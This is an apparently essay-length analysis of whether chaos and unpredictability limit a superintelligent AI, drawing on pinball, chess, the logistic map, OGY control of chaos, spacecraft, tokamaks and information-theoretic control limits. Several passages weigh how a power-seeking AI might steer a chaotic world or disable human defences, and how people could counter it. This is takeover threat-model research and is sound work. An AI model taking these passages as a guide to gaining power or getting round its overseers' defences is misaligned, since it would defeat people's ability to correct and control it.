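Curry Guinn had published a bolder version of this case three years earlier, in the proceedings of an AI conference. Guinn (2020), in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, starts from the idea that the main purpose of cognition is to predict the future and plan accordingly. He then measures how much better prediction gets as knowledge increases. One of his examples is a quantity x that changes once a second by the rule

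next x = x² − 1.9

Starting from 0.5, x jumps around between −2 and 2 and never repeats. If x is an object's position in metres and the first measurement is wrong by about the width of an atom, the forecast lasts 49 seconds before it is off by more than half. A measurement a million times more accurate extends this to 74 seconds, and one accurate to the Planck length extends it to only 3.14 times the original 49 seconds. In an example with three bodies moving under gravity, improving the precision from the width of an atom to about the Planck length extended the forecast from 1,865 seconds to 10,394.

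Guinn also looked for diminishing returns in chess, where the difficulty comes from the number of possible continuations. He had the program Stockfish choose moves in 100 half-finished games after searches of different lengths, and compared its choices with the best three moves from a search of 2^34 positions, which took about four hours. Stockfish was as likely to find one of these moves after searching 2^23 positions as after searching 2^30, which is 128 times as many. Beyond about half a million positions, each doubling of the search changed its choice only about 5% of the time.

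Guinn concludes from this that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than humans at predicting and planning. He thinks they are unlikely to outperform us by a wide margin, partly because we could use our own machines against them. Yet he also says that a player who finds a better move just 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70% of games. A trading program that predicts five seconds further ahead than its rivals could dominate a market. Such large rewards for small improvements make his reassuring conclusion hard to accept.

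His chess example has another problem. Stockfish gained less and less from searching longer, but Guinn mentions that AlphaZero, which used a neural network to judge positions differently, beat it easily in a 1,000-game match. We therefore can't infer the limit of performance at a task from diminishing returns to one method. Guinn expected neural networks to stop improving too, whatever their size and however much data they had, but they have improved enormously since.

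Other writers have argued from limits on prediction to limits on AI. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, used a model of a reasoning agent, rather than chaos, to argue that an AI can improve its predictions only so far by modifying itself. Ganguly (2025) treats the finite prediction horizon of chaotic systems as one of two strict bounds on algorithmic intelligence. The other is Gödel's result that no consistent formal system capable of arithmetic can prove every truth it can express. All these arguments need a further reason to think that an agent needs the predictions in question to achieve its goals.

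### How experts play pinball

Heninger argues that if you can't predict what will happen, you can't plan a strategy that works consistently. He acknowledges that some people are nevertheless much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper, hold it, and aim for a ramp that scores a lot of points and brings the ball back to the flippers. They score mostly by keeping the ball out of the chaotic parts of the table. Heninger calls the result "a pretty boring game" and suspects that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring back the chaos.

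One reader replied that this concession gives up the main point. The essay is meant to show a limit on how well any intelligence could play, but its calculation is about a table with nobody playing. The best human players can keep a ball going almost indefinitely, by one account for days, until they are too tired to continue. On some machines, they can keep scoring until the counter overflows. The reader also asked whether Heninger would have concluded anything different if the answer had been 120 bounces, or 1,200. If not, the actual answer of 12 is not evidence about skill.

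I think this objection succeeds. Catching the ball stops the error from accumulating, because earlier bounces barely affect the state of a ball at rest on a flipper. The player can start again with a small error and needs to predict only the next shot. Some of the complications of a real table, such as friction, ramps and flippers, also make the ball easier to predict. This undermines Heninger's claim that a real table must be harder to predict than his simplified one because it is more complicated.

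The reply's broader point is that speed, foresight and force can partly replace one another. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after every bounce and knew its path to a tenth of a millimetre. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, so nudges of that size would keep the ball on course indefinitely. A player who could act only after every third bounce would need nudges of more than a centimetre, or measurements 25 times as precise to keep the nudges at half a millimetre.

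Engineers often control unpredictable systems by reacting quickly. The plasma in an experimental fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but fast and fairly simple controllers hold it in place. Researchers at the Ishikawa laboratory in Japan built a robot hand that wins at rock-paper-scissors by watching its opponent's hand through a high-speed camera and reacting before a person can notice. It needs no insight into the opponent's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the study of chaos with producing methods for controlling it, as well as with drawing attention to the limits of prediction.

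An agent can also choose where to intervene. Someone who wants to reduce hurricane damage might try to disrupt a storm as it forms, or steer it later. If neither works, they could change tax and insurance rules decades in advance so that fewer people build houses on the coast. This last plan only requires knowing that hurricanes will keep coming, not forecasting any particular one.

Sometimes an agent can ignore the chaotic part of its surroundings. For example, an agent might have two options, one that leads into a system nobody can predict even a step ahead and another that always gives the largest possible reward. The best policy is to take the reward every time, and an agent can learn this without understanding the chaotic system. So the amount of chaos in an environment doesn't by itself determine how well an agent can do there.

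Finally, theorems about bouncing balls don't rule out cheating. Someone who badly wanted a high score could move the ball with a magnet, pay a professional to play, open the back of the machine, replace its chips or fake the number on the display.

### What the reply leaves open

To control a chaotic system, a controller must see errors while they are still small and be able to push hard enough to correct them. Some people who agree with the reply therefore overstate the case when they say that the difficulty of predicting a system has nothing to do with the difficulty of controlling it. AI Impacts states a similar condition in *Chaos in Humans*, which says that the controller's signals must be of the same sort as the disturbances and must arrive before the errors grow. A player with no flippers and no way to touch the table is still limited to about 12 bounces.

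A pinball machine also doesn't resist. In the discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one commenter pointed out that other agents can use feedback too. Agents that check and correct their surroundings more often than an intruder does can cancel its small nudges, even if they are less intelligent. They can also base some decisions on random numbers so the intruder can't predict them. This is a better reason for hope than the pinball calculation, though it depends on people noticing that something needs correcting and on the AI being unable to disable their defences first.

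Another reader compared the situation to a handicap game of Go, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. Even a perfect player limited to legal moves will lose to an average one with enough extra stones. Likewise, an AI that lacked the necessary information and equipment could not carry out its plans, however clever. Someone replied that people who aren't worried about AI are trying to give it as many stones as they can. Both points make sense to me. What an AI can do depends partly on the access people give it, and the pinball calculation leaves that out.

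### The same argument applied to people

A separate objection is that the argument from chaos would also rule out progress that humans have already made. According to the argument, a superintelligence could not achieve much more than we do, because plans depend on predictions, chaos is common, and nobody can predict chaotic systems for long. This reasoning isn't specific to machines, so someone in 1800 could have used it to argue that humans would never achieve much more than they already had. The pinball calculation was as true then as it is now, and people went on to build power stations and land on the moon.

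Defenders of the argument could answer that humans have already found most of the world's regularities, and that what remains is mostly chaos. This would explain why the same limits allowed so much progress in the past but would allow a superintelligence little more. But it is very hard to show. A defender would have to leave room for the progress we still expect humans to make, and rule out every way of avoiding chaotic systems or making them more predictable. Without such an argument, we can only guess how much regularity remains to be found, and I see no good reason to be confident that there is little left.

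The objection is a bigger problem for Guinn than for AI Impacts. He draws a conclusion about the abilities of superintelligent machines in general, while Heninger and Johnson claim only that some tasks have low ceilings on performance. They also acknowledge that many of the systems we care about involve so many variables that it is hard to prove whether or when they are chaotic, and that people can sometimes engineer the chaos out of a system or control which pattern of chaotic motion occurs. AI Impacts concludes that fewer systems are truly unpredictable than are chaotic, and that each case needs checking. It also doubts that humans aided by narrower AI could compete with a superintelligence, because intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems and humans are bad at many things that aren't chaotic.

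AI Impacts adds that anyone who makes plans has a reason to reduce the chaos around them, because a predictable world is easier to plan for. It compares this to the political scientist James C. Scott's observation that planned forests, farms and cities tend to be simpler than unplanned ones. An AI with ambitious goals would have the same reason to simplify its surroundings, and with enough resources it could make its own forecasts more reliable by doing so. Chaos might then limit it less than it did at the start.

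## How small pushes can steer a chaotic system

An agent can control a chaotic system without removing the chaos, because the effect of a small deliberate push grows as fast as a small error does. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott and Spano, 1995) calls it paradoxical that the same sensitivity prevents long-range prediction and allows control by tiny perturbations.

A simple equation shows how this works. Biologists use the logistic map as a rough model of an insect population from one year to the next:

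next x = r x (1 − x)

Here x is the population as a share of the largest possible one, and r measures how fast the insects breed. When r is 2.9, x settles at 0.655, and raising r by 0.05 moves it only to 0.661. When r is 3.9, the map is chaotic, and x jumps around between about 0.095 and 0.975 without ever repeating. Yet someone who watches x and can vary r by up to 0.05 each year can hold the population at 0.744, make it alternate between 0.359 and 0.897, or keep it in one of many longer cycles.

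In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed how small pushes can steer a chaotic system. They concluded that chaos can be a great advantage to a designer, because a chaotic machine could switch between several jobs without being rebuilt. A machine that runs in one steady cycle barely responds to small adjustments, so changing what it does requires large ones.

### The method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke

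A typical chaotic system contains infinitely many repeating cycles, called periodic orbits. If the system started exactly on one of them, it would follow it forever. But these orbits are unstable, so the slightest deviation grows. The system passes near one orbit, drifts away and later comes near another. Given enough time, it comes close to all of them. The method uses this in four steps.

1. Record the system for a while and look for moments when it almost repeats itself, which reveal the unstable orbits. Choose the orbit with the most useful behaviour.
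2. Measure how fast deviations from that orbit grow, and how far a small change in some adjustable quantity, such as a voltage, moves the system.
3. Leave the system alone until it wanders close to the chosen orbit.
4. Once per cycle, measure the deviation and change the adjustable quantity by just enough to cancel it. If the deviation is too large to cancel, set the quantity back to normal and wait for the next approach.

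The method works without equations for the system. A record of one variable is enough, because its recent values can stand in for the unmeasured variables. In a system with several variables, deviations grow in some directions and shrink in others, so the controller only needs to cancel the growing part.

Ott and colleagues only choose among orbits that the system already passes near. A superintelligence using their method could make a rare state last, but it could not bring about a state that the system never comes close to.

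### The logistic map, step by step

With r at 3.9, the value of x that reproduces itself is

x* = 1 − 1/r = 0.744

The slope of the map there is 2 − r, or −1.9. A small deviation therefore nearly doubles at each step and changes sign. Raising r by a small amount c raises the next x by x*(1 − x*)c, or 0.191c. If d is the current deviation from x*, then

next d ≈ −1.9d + 0.191c

To make the next deviation zero, the controller sets c to about 10d.

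Suppose x is 0.747, which is 0.0034 above the fixed point. The controller raises r by 0.034 for one step. The next x is within about 0.0001 of the fixed point, and the one after that is within a millionth. Without control, the deviation would nearly double each step, and within about eight steps x would again be moving over its whole range.

If r may change by at most 0.05, the controller can only cancel deviations of up to about 0.005, so it has to wait until x lands in a window about 0.01 wide. If x spent equal time in every part of its range, this would happen about once every 90 steps. The true figure is somewhat different because x spends more time in some parts than others.

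A weaker push means a longer wait. If r may change by only 0.005, the window is a tenth as wide and the average wait is about 900 steps. Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues derive this inverse relation for systems with one variable in *The control of chaos* (2000). Ott and colleagues found that the wait grows faster in systems with two variables. They tested their formula on the Hénon map, a standard two-variable example, starting from 128 random states for each size of push. With their settings, the formula implies that a push ten times weaker makes the wait about 15 times longer.

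Small random disturbances (noise) can also push x out of the window. The controller cancels the deviation it measures, so the next deviation is roughly the noise that arrives in the meantime. If that is more than 0.005, control fails and the wait starts again. The table below assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and that the wait averages 90 steps.

| Standard deviation of the noise in x | Average steps before control fails | Share of time under control |
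|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.7 million | over 99.9% |
| 0.0015 | 1,200 | 93% |
| 0.002 | 80 | 47% |
| 0.003 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.005 | 3 | 3% |

When the noise triples from 0.001 to 0.003, the controller goes from almost complete success to almost complete failure. Measurement errors disrupt control more than noise of the same size, because the map multiplies them by 1.9 before the controller can respond.

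Khovanov, Khovanova and McClintock studied these failures with r at 3.8 in *Noise-induced failures of chaos stabilization*. Under the method of Ott and colleagues, a single large kick ended control, so there was no warning. Under a second method, which adjusts x directly and corrects only part of each deviation, failures built up over several steps, and a well-timed extra push could prevent many of them.

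A controller can also switch the system from one cycle to another. It stops pushing, lets the system drift until it comes near the next cycle, then starts pushing again. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* describes a simulation, again with r at 3.8, that held cycles of one, two, four, five and seven steps in turn. It held each cycle for 2,000 steps while changing r by at most 0.1%.

### Steering towards a target

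Some systems would take far too long to reach a chosen region by chance. Targeting is the use of small pushes to steer a system there much sooner.

In the logistic map, changing r by 0.05 moves the next x by at most about 0.0125 in either direction. Differences between possible paths then grow with a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.5 per step. After about seven steps, the values that x could have reached cover most of its range, so some choice of push will take it into the window. The number of steps comes from the same formula as how long a forecast stays usable, with the push in place of the initial error. Making the push ten times weaker therefore adds only about five steps, whereas it makes the wait without targeting ten times longer.

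But targeting requires a forecast. To choose a push that brings x into the window seven steps later, the controller must know the starting value of x to within about 0.00014, unless it corrects the path along the way. *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990) introduced the technique and found that it still worked in simulations with a little noise or small errors in the model.

Targeting saves more time in more complicated systems. A double rotor consists of two rods, one turning about a fixed pivot and the other about the end of the first. Regular kicks keep them moving. Four numbers describe the rotor's state at each kick, and small differences can grow in two independent directions. In simulations, targeting moved the rotor from one unstable orbit to another in as few as 12 kicks on average, compared with typically 10,000 or more without it.

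Kostelich, Grebogi and colleagues (1993) tried a much smaller target, about 0.0001 across, on the same kind of rotor. They reached it in an average of 35 kicks, compared with roughly 100 billion without targeting. The set of states that the rotor visits has a fractional dimension of about 2.8, so a region this small contains about 0.0001^2.8 of it, or one part in 100 billion. As a target shrinks, the time to reach it by chance grows as a power of 1/width, while the time to steer there grows only with the logarithm of 1/width.

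Small pushes can also affect which of two lasting outcomes a system reaches. Boccaletti and colleagues describe a simulated system in which about half of all starting states lead to each outcome. The boundary between the two sets is a fractal, so intricate that many states lie close to it. By changing one parameter by less than 1%, a controller raised the share of starting states that reached the preferred outcome from 50% to about 70%. In another system, with an even more tangled boundary, the share rose from 56% to 86%.

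An agent trying to gain power might care more about this result than about holding a cycle, because it would have to tip the outcome only once. But the pushes worked because so many states were near the boundary. When a system is already well on its way to one outcome, small pushes can't redirect it to the other.

### Ribbons, fluids and hearts

William Ditto and his colleagues ran the first laboratory test of the Ott-Grebogi-Yorke method in 1990, using a thin metal ribbon, 10 centimetres long, whose stiffness changes in a magnetic field. An oscillating field made the ribbon bend back and forth chaotically, a little less than once a second. Boccaletti and colleagues report that the experimenters used 2,350 measurements of the ribbon's position to work out how to control it, then kept it in a regular motion for about 64 hours, or more than 200,000 cycles. They never changed the field by more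 than 9%. *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) reports the first laboratory demonstration of targeting.

Miyoshi and Sun controlled Lorenz's equations in simulation, and similar control has also worked in physical systems. Singer and Bau heated the lower half of an upright ring of fluid and cooled the upper half. The fluid's motion in such a ring roughly follows Lorenz's three equations, including the irregular reversals of direction. They stopped the reversals by varying the heater's power in response to a temperature difference across the ring. Other groups have controlled chaotic circuits, chemical reactions and lasers.

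Alan Garfinkel and colleagues experimented on a piece of rabbit heart muscle that was beating irregularly. They could make a beat come early by stimulating the muscle, but they couldn't delay one. Even so, they got the muscle into a pattern that repeated every three beats. The experiment controlled only a piece of tissue and was not a treatment for patients. In fibrillation, disordered waves spread across the whole heart, and in 2000 Boccaletti and colleagues still considered the control of such spreading patterns an open problem.

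A similar technique can also keep a system irregular. Steven Schiff and his colleagues did this in slices of rat hippocampus, a part of the brain, because epileptic seizures involve too much synchrony.

Some unstable systems don't even need observation. If the pivot of a rigid pendulum vibrates up and down fast enough, the pendulum balances upside down. For a pendulum of length l, the condition is roughly

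a²ω² > 2gl

where a is how far the pivot moves from its middle position, ω is 2π times the number of vibrations per second, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 20-centimetre pendulum with a pivot that moves one centimetre each way will stay up if it vibrates more than about 32 times a second. Nobody has to measure which way the pendulum is falling.

A steady rhythm can suppress chaos as well as stabilize an upside-down pendulum, which is unstable but not chaotic. Azevedo and Rezende suppressed chaos in magnetic waves in a crystal by adding an oscillating field about 10,000 times weaker than the constant field already there. They found the right frequencies by trying many. So a chaotic system can sometimes be controlled without feedback, though here it took continual pushes and many trials.

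### Spacecraft on chaotic paths

Navigators were using chaos to steer spacecraft before Ott and colleagues published their method. A spacecraft moving under the gravity of two or more large bodies can follow a chaotic path, so a small engine burn may greatly change where it ends up.

According to NASA's *ISEE-3/ICE*, the probe ISEE-3 was observing the solar wind from a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth when its managers decided to move it. In 1982 they chose a comet, Giacobini-Zinner, as its target. After five flybys of the Moon, the last only about 120 kilometres above the surface, the probe left the Earth-Moon system. In September 1985 it became the first spacecraft to fly past a comet, at a distance of 7,862 kilometres. The route from its old orbit took fifteen engine burns, of which the navigators had planned only four. They steered the probe by feedback control, with the Moon's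 gravity supplying most of the force.

The Japanese probe Hiten had too little fuel for the large burn that usually slows a spacecraft into lunar orbit. Its navigators instead sent it far beyond the Moon, where the Sun's gravity altered its path enough for the Moon to capture it without that burn. NASA dates the temporary capture to October 1991, and JAXA, Japan's space agency, says Hiten entered lunar orbit in February 1992.

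*Low Energy Transfer to the Moon* (Koon, Lo and colleagues, 2001) presents a systematic way to design such routes. In part of the journey, a tiny change in velocity can greatly change the destination. The paper's example route needs only one mid-course correction, of 34 metres per second, and uses about 20% less on-board fuel than the usual route. *A method for the construction of a lunar transfer trajectory* reports a saving of 5 to 10% for an earlier version of the technique.

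The small correction is enough only because a rocket has already added about 3,150 metres per second to the spacecraft's speed in low Earth orbit, more than 90 times as much as the correction. These routes are also slow. *Using chaos to guide a spacecraft to the Moon* (2000) explains that a chaotic path can wander in one region for a long time before crossing into the next, and proposes targeting as a way to shorten the trip. An agent with little force may therefore need a long time, as well as some way to reach a place where small pushes matter.

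### Holding a plasma in place

Fusion researchers have to control a system that changes faster. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. *Praxist* (2026) describes a simulated tokamak, modelled on Britain's MAST Upgrade, in which the plasma quickly drifts up or down unless it is controlled. The controller adjusts the voltages of 12 magnetic coils 2,000 times a second to keep up to nine quantities on target, including the plasma's position, shape and electric current.

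Conventional controllers estimate the plasma's shape from magnetic sensors and rely on simplified equations. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to control the plasma by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports the first use of such a network for magnetic control on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The network controlled the real plasma without first reconstructing its shape, reached its targets on the first attempt with no further tuning, and kept control through sudden changes in the plasma.

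*An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise shaping of real plasma in the Swiss tokamak TCV, and simulations in which a single network handled many shapes. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites related research on machines in China and South Korea, including a controller for China's EAST designed to hold the plasma's shape through large disturbances.

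This is good evidence that fast feedback can control a few overall properties of a very complicated system. The controllers do this without steering the turbulence inside the plasma. But the vertical drift is an ordinary instability rather than chaos. A planner might similarly control some important totals in an economy or a war without controlling individual events, provided the planner can adjust something that affects those totals.

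### What made control possible

These systems have few variables that matter, or at least few that the controller has to manage. The ribbon's motion involves only a few, and the tokamak controller tracks nine quantities rather than every particle. Lasers with many interacting modes were harder to control. Rajarshi Roy's group could stabilise one at high power, but if they then changed the power supplied to it, they lost control unless they readjusted the controller.

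The controllers also had good models. Engineers knew the laws of gravity and could simulate the plasma, and the ribbon repeated its motions often enough for Ditto's group to learn its behaviour from data. In the DIII-D work, control depended heavily on how well the simulator reproduced the plasma's changing internal conditions. An agent trying to steer a political crisis would have no equations this reliable and few close repetitions to learn from, although it could study many roughly similar crises.

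Measurement and response were fast compared with the growth of errors. Ditto's computer took about a thousandth of an oscillation to calculate each correction. In Roy's laser, an oscillation could end before a computer finished the calculation, so the group used a simpler rule that fed back the difference between the laser's output and a fixed reference level. An AI dealing with people would rarely be limited by how fast it thinks, but it might have to wait weeks to see an action's effect. How small an influence can still work then depends on the information the AI receives and the disturbances it faces.

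None of these systems had an opponent, either. In the logistic example, suppose an opponent can also change r after the controller has chosen its correction. A change of about 0.026, just over half of what the controller is allowed, is enough to push x out of the window. If the controller then has to wait 90 steps for x to return, the opponent can keep x out of the window most of the time by acting only occasionally. Targeting would bring x back in about seven steps, so the opponent would have to act much more often to do the same.

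## How small a share of the world is too small to steer it

The metal ribbon, the plasma and the spacecraft were small systems, and their controllers could act on the variables that mattered. An AI acting in the wider world would directly set only a tiny part of the world's state, while billions of people, the weather and everything else set the rest. Some people conclude that it could not steer the world much.

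1. An agent directly sets only a small part of the world's state.
2. Much of the rest is sensitive to small differences, and the agent can't see all of it.
3. Differences that the agent doesn't see grow as fast as the effects of its own actions.
4. So by the time one of its actions has had a large effect, unseen differences have had effects just as large.
5. So the agent can't choose the outcome, however intelligent it is.

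Published versions of this argument tend to give only part of it. AI Impacts comes closest when it rejects the boxed AI's plan because the chain of events must at some point meet something unpredictable. But that objection is about forecasting and doesn't depend on the size of the agent's share. A forum post about noise supplies the missing step. If one butterfly can change a hurricane's course by flapping its wings, so can every other butterfly. Someone who owns one butterfly and doesn't know what the others are doing can't tell which flap would send the hurricane where they want it to go.

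The post illustrates this with a long list of random whole numbers from 1 to 10. Anyone who knows all the numbers can work out whether their sum is even or odd, but if a single number is missing, the others don't help at all. One commenter objected that this is a special case, because if the missing number is even five times out of six, the known numbers still allow a good guess. That is true, but the advantage shrinks quickly as more such numbers go missing. The guess is right 83% of the time with one missing, 57% with five, and 51% with ten.

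The argument leaves out when the agent acts and what it knows by then. Suppose an agent may choose one number in the same list of a thousand, so its share is one in a thousand whenever it chooses. Choosing first doesn't change the odds, but if it chooses last, after seeing the running total, it decides the result every time.

The commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* drew the opposite conclusion from the same sensitivity, calling chaotic systems "steerable systems" and thinking that even a tiny influence could be enough. The owner of the butterfly and this commenter agree about the physics but differ over how much the agent knows when it acts and what happens afterwards.

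Another forum writer has used the argument to claim that an AI can control a smaller share of its own side effects as it becomes more complex. A sceptic asked what about the real world would defeat every possible mind, however well that mind could monitor events and intervene. Part of the answer comes from control theory.

### Why unseen things count as noise

The argument treats whatever the agent can't see as random, even if the world follows fixed laws. Ebtekar (2021), in *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, explains why this can be reasonable. For example, multiplying 0.31415926 by ten and dropping the whole-number part moves every digit one place to the left. If this step is repeated, an observer who can read only the first digit after the decimal point sees 3, then 1, then 4, then 1, and can't work out the next digit from the one before. The rule involves no chance, but each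 step brings up a digit that was previously too small to see.

Ebtekar builds a model universe from a rule of this kind and proves that, to an observer with a coarse view, it is exactly as unpredictable as a universe with real randomness. The real world is a little less extreme, because knowing more about the small scale improves some forecasts. An agent with better instruments therefore faces less disturbance than one with worse instruments in the same place at the same time.

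### How much an agent has to observe

Control theorists can measure what an agent doesn't know in bits. If a system is equally likely to be in any of eight states, the agent lacks three bits, because three yes-or-no answers would identify the state. To steer the system into one chosen state, the agent must bring that number down to zero. In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much observation can help:

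uncertainty removed with feedback ≤ most that could be removed without observing + bits observed

Each bit that a controller observes lets it remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty. This theorem holds for any controller, so a superintelligence could waste fewer of its observations than a person does, but it could not exceed that limit.

Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example works like a coin under a cup. The controller may turn the coin over or leave it alone, but without looking, it can't make heads more likely than tails. Looking first gives it one bit of information, which is enough to get heads every time. Small adjustments to a chaotic system work similarly. Touchette and Lloyd consider the logistic map under the method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, and assume that the map stays chaotic at every setting the controller may use. Under that assumption, a controller that adjusts the map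 without observing it is just another disturbance.

Some actions need no observation because they lead to the same result from many starting points. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd give the hand brake as an example of this open-loop control, since it stops a car whatever the car was doing. Similarly, someone can stop a factory by cutting its power without knowing what each machine is doing. The theorem's first term accounts for such actions, so the theorem limits delicate steering much more than brute force.

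Holding an unstable system steady requires a minimum rate of information. If an agent knows x to within some interval, and differences grow fivefold at each step, then after one step the interval is five times as wide. A message of n bits can distinguish at most 2^n cases, so it lets the agent narrow the interval by a factor of at most 2^n. To offset the fivefold growth, the agent needs an average of at least log2(5), or about 2.3, bits per step. Errors in Heninger's pinball grow at least this fast, so keeping the ball on course would take at least 2.3 bits per bounce.

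Control theorists call the general result the data-rate theorem. Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, give it for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes:

bits per step ≥ sum of log2(growth factor) over all the unstable directions

Directions in which differences shrink add nothing to the sum. If differences grow fivefold per step in one direction and double in another, controlling the system takes 3.3 bits per step, even if differences shrink in a thousand other directions.

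These amounts are small by the standards of modern communications. Controlling a system with a million unstable directions, where errors in each direction double daily, would take a million bits a day. That is 125 kilobytes, less than most phone photographs. So the amount of data is unlikely to stop an AI. Getting data about the right directions in time to use it is harder. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that over a noisy link, every unstable direction also needs its own reliable stream of messages.

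The agent doesn't have to know beforehand how large the disturbances will be. Proofs of the exact minimum data rate assumed a known bound on them, but *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems under data-rate constraints* (2026) presents a method that works without one. The basic version needs a higher rate than the theoretical minimum, but a more tailored version can get arbitrarily close to it. However, this work assumes the agent can push as hard as it needs to, which a real agent can't.

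### What better control costs

The data-rate theorem gives the point at which control becomes possible, but not how good that control can be. It also doesn't help with systems that are stable but constantly disturbed by noise. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit that covers both. If a controller that has been holding a system steady suddenly stops, uncertainty about the system starts to rise. The controller must have been using at least as much information per second as the initial rate of that rise.

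The proof starts from the fact that the overall spread of states stays the same while control lasts. The controller must therefore remove uncertainty exactly as fast as the system's own motion adds it, and it can't remove more than it learns. This limit holds even if the controller uses its whole memory of past observations and actions.

Leighton and colleagues calculate how much information a controller needs to correct a switch that flips at random between right and wrong, on average once a second. Their formula implies that keeping the switch right 70% of the time takes at least 0.5 bits a second. The minimum rises to 2.5 bits a second for 90%, 6.5 for 99%, and 9.9 for 99.9%. Perfect control would need an unlimited rate. The controller that uses the least information sometimes flips a switch that was already right, because never making this mistake would require more information.

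Rough steering can take very little information, and an agent with modest aims may need no more than that. Bacteria find food by swimming towards higher concentrations of certain chemicals, and Leighton and colleagues cite an estimate that they do so using about a hundredth of a bit per second. The bacteria drift in the right direction without following any particular path.

The new limit applies only to holding a system in a steady condition. Leighton and colleagues don't address how to move a system from one state to another by a deadline, which they leave for later work. An agent that wanted to seize power would face that problem first and the problem of keeping power afterwards.

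### Exact and coarse targets

How much information an agent needs also depends on how exact its target is. Kawan (2020), in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, extends the data-rate theorem to a class of chaotic systems and asks what it takes to keep such a system within a region, rather than at a point. The answer is at least

total instability − instability that doesn't lead out of the region

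with both measured in bits per step. Kawan proves that this lower limit is the true minimum in some special cases, including the one where the region contains an attractor, a set of states towards which the system moves by itself. The controller then needs no continuing information at all.

For example, suppose a rule triples small differences at each step. Each time, a third of the states in the chosen region leave it, while the other two thirds land back inside and spread over it again. Holding the system at one exact point takes log2(3), or 1.58 bits per step. Keeping it anywhere in the region may take as little as 0.58 bits per step, because one bit of the instability only moves states around inside the region.

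In the logistic map with r at 3.9, the information needed for control depends on how precise the target is. Holding x at 0.744, where deviations grow by a factor of 1.9, takes 0.93 bits per step. Keeping x between 0.095 and 0.975 takes none, because x never leaves that range on its own. Premise 5 of the small-share argument is therefore too broad, since an agent that can't choose the exact outcome may still be able to choose the kind of outcome.

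### A threshold for pushes

All of these results concern information. To see how hard an agent must push, consider a toy case with a single quantity:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here x is the distance between some quantity and the value the agent wants, and a is the factor by which that distance grows in one step. The agent's push u can be at most U, its control authority, and the disturbance w can be at most W. Real systems are all more complicated than this illustration.

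First suppose that the agent sees x without delay. It can push by −ax, which cancels everything except the latest disturbance, so x is never more than W. But one step later that W has grown to aW, and the agent must cancel it again. Control therefore requires

U ≥ aW

If U is any smaller, an unlucky run of disturbances will carry x away faster than the agent can bring it back.

Now suppose that the agent's observations are d steps old. Each disturbance has grown by a factor of a^d before the agent learns of it, and grows by another factor of a before the correction takes effect. The requirement becomes

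U ≥ a^(d+1) W

The table shows how many times larger than the worst disturbance the agent's push must be.

| Delay in steps | Growth of 1.1 per step | Growth of 2 per step | Growth of 5 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 4 | 25 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 16 | 625 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 2,048 | 49 million |

The delay an agent can tolerate grows only logarithmically with how hard it can push. When x doubles at each step, an agent that can push a thousand times harder than the worst disturbance can tolerate a delay of eight steps, and one that can push a million times harder can tolerate 18. The same logarithmic returns limit forecasts.

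Foresight helps more, because only the part of a disturbance that the agent fails to foresee has time to grow. If x doubles at each step and the delay is three steps, an agent that foresees nothing needs a push of 16W. An agent that knows 90% of each disturbance by the time it strikes needs only 2.5W, with 0.9W to cancel the part it knew about and 1.6W for the rest. Intelligence could therefore lower the threshold a good deal, but would not remove it.

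The agent must also know what its pushes will do. *Stabilization of uncertain systems using quantized and lossy observations and uncertain control inputs* (2015) studies controllers whose actions have uncertain effects, and notes that a large push then adds to the controller's uncertainty about the state. In the toy case without delay, suppose that each push may turn out stronger or weaker than intended by a fraction e, which varies unpredictably. The requirement becomes

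U ≥ aW/(1 − ae)

When x doubles at each step, an error of 10% raises the push needed from 2W to 2.5W, and an error of 40% raises it to 10W. At 50%, no push is large enough. This may matter more in politics than in engineering, because people who try to influence a crowd or a government often get a much stronger or weaker reaction than they expected.

### Where the agent's share comes in

The threshold doesn't depend on the agent's share of the world's variables. Suppose the world has a million variables and only one is unstable. An agent that can push on only that variable can hold it steady if it meets the condition on U, while an agent that sets the other 999,999 but has no way to affect the unstable one can't.

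The best version of the small-share argument is that a small share means large disturbances, because everyone else is pushing too. If a million people each push on the same quantity as hard as the agent does, independently and in random directions, most of their pushes cancel out, and what remains is typically about a thousand times the agent's push. If they all push the same way, it is a million times. An agent in this position would fail because many unforeseen pushes affected the quantity it cared about, so anyone using the argument has to show that this would happen. But most people's actions have little to do with any given quantity, and an agent can foresee some of the rest.

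The toy case also shows what is right about premise 3. Suppose the agent pushes once, as hard as it can, and then does nothing. Because x doubles at each step, the effect of the push and the combined effect of the later disturbances grow at the same rate. If U is less than 2W, the disturbances can reverse the push's effect. If U is much more than 2W, the push permanently determines whether x grows in the positive or the negative direction, though the agent can't predict how far it will be at a given time. In a bounded chaotic system even this influence is soon lost, because x turns back and the paths it could take after different pushes mix together. In a system that can settle into one of two lasting conditions, a single well-timed push might determine which one.

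### Whether the pushes reach what is unstable

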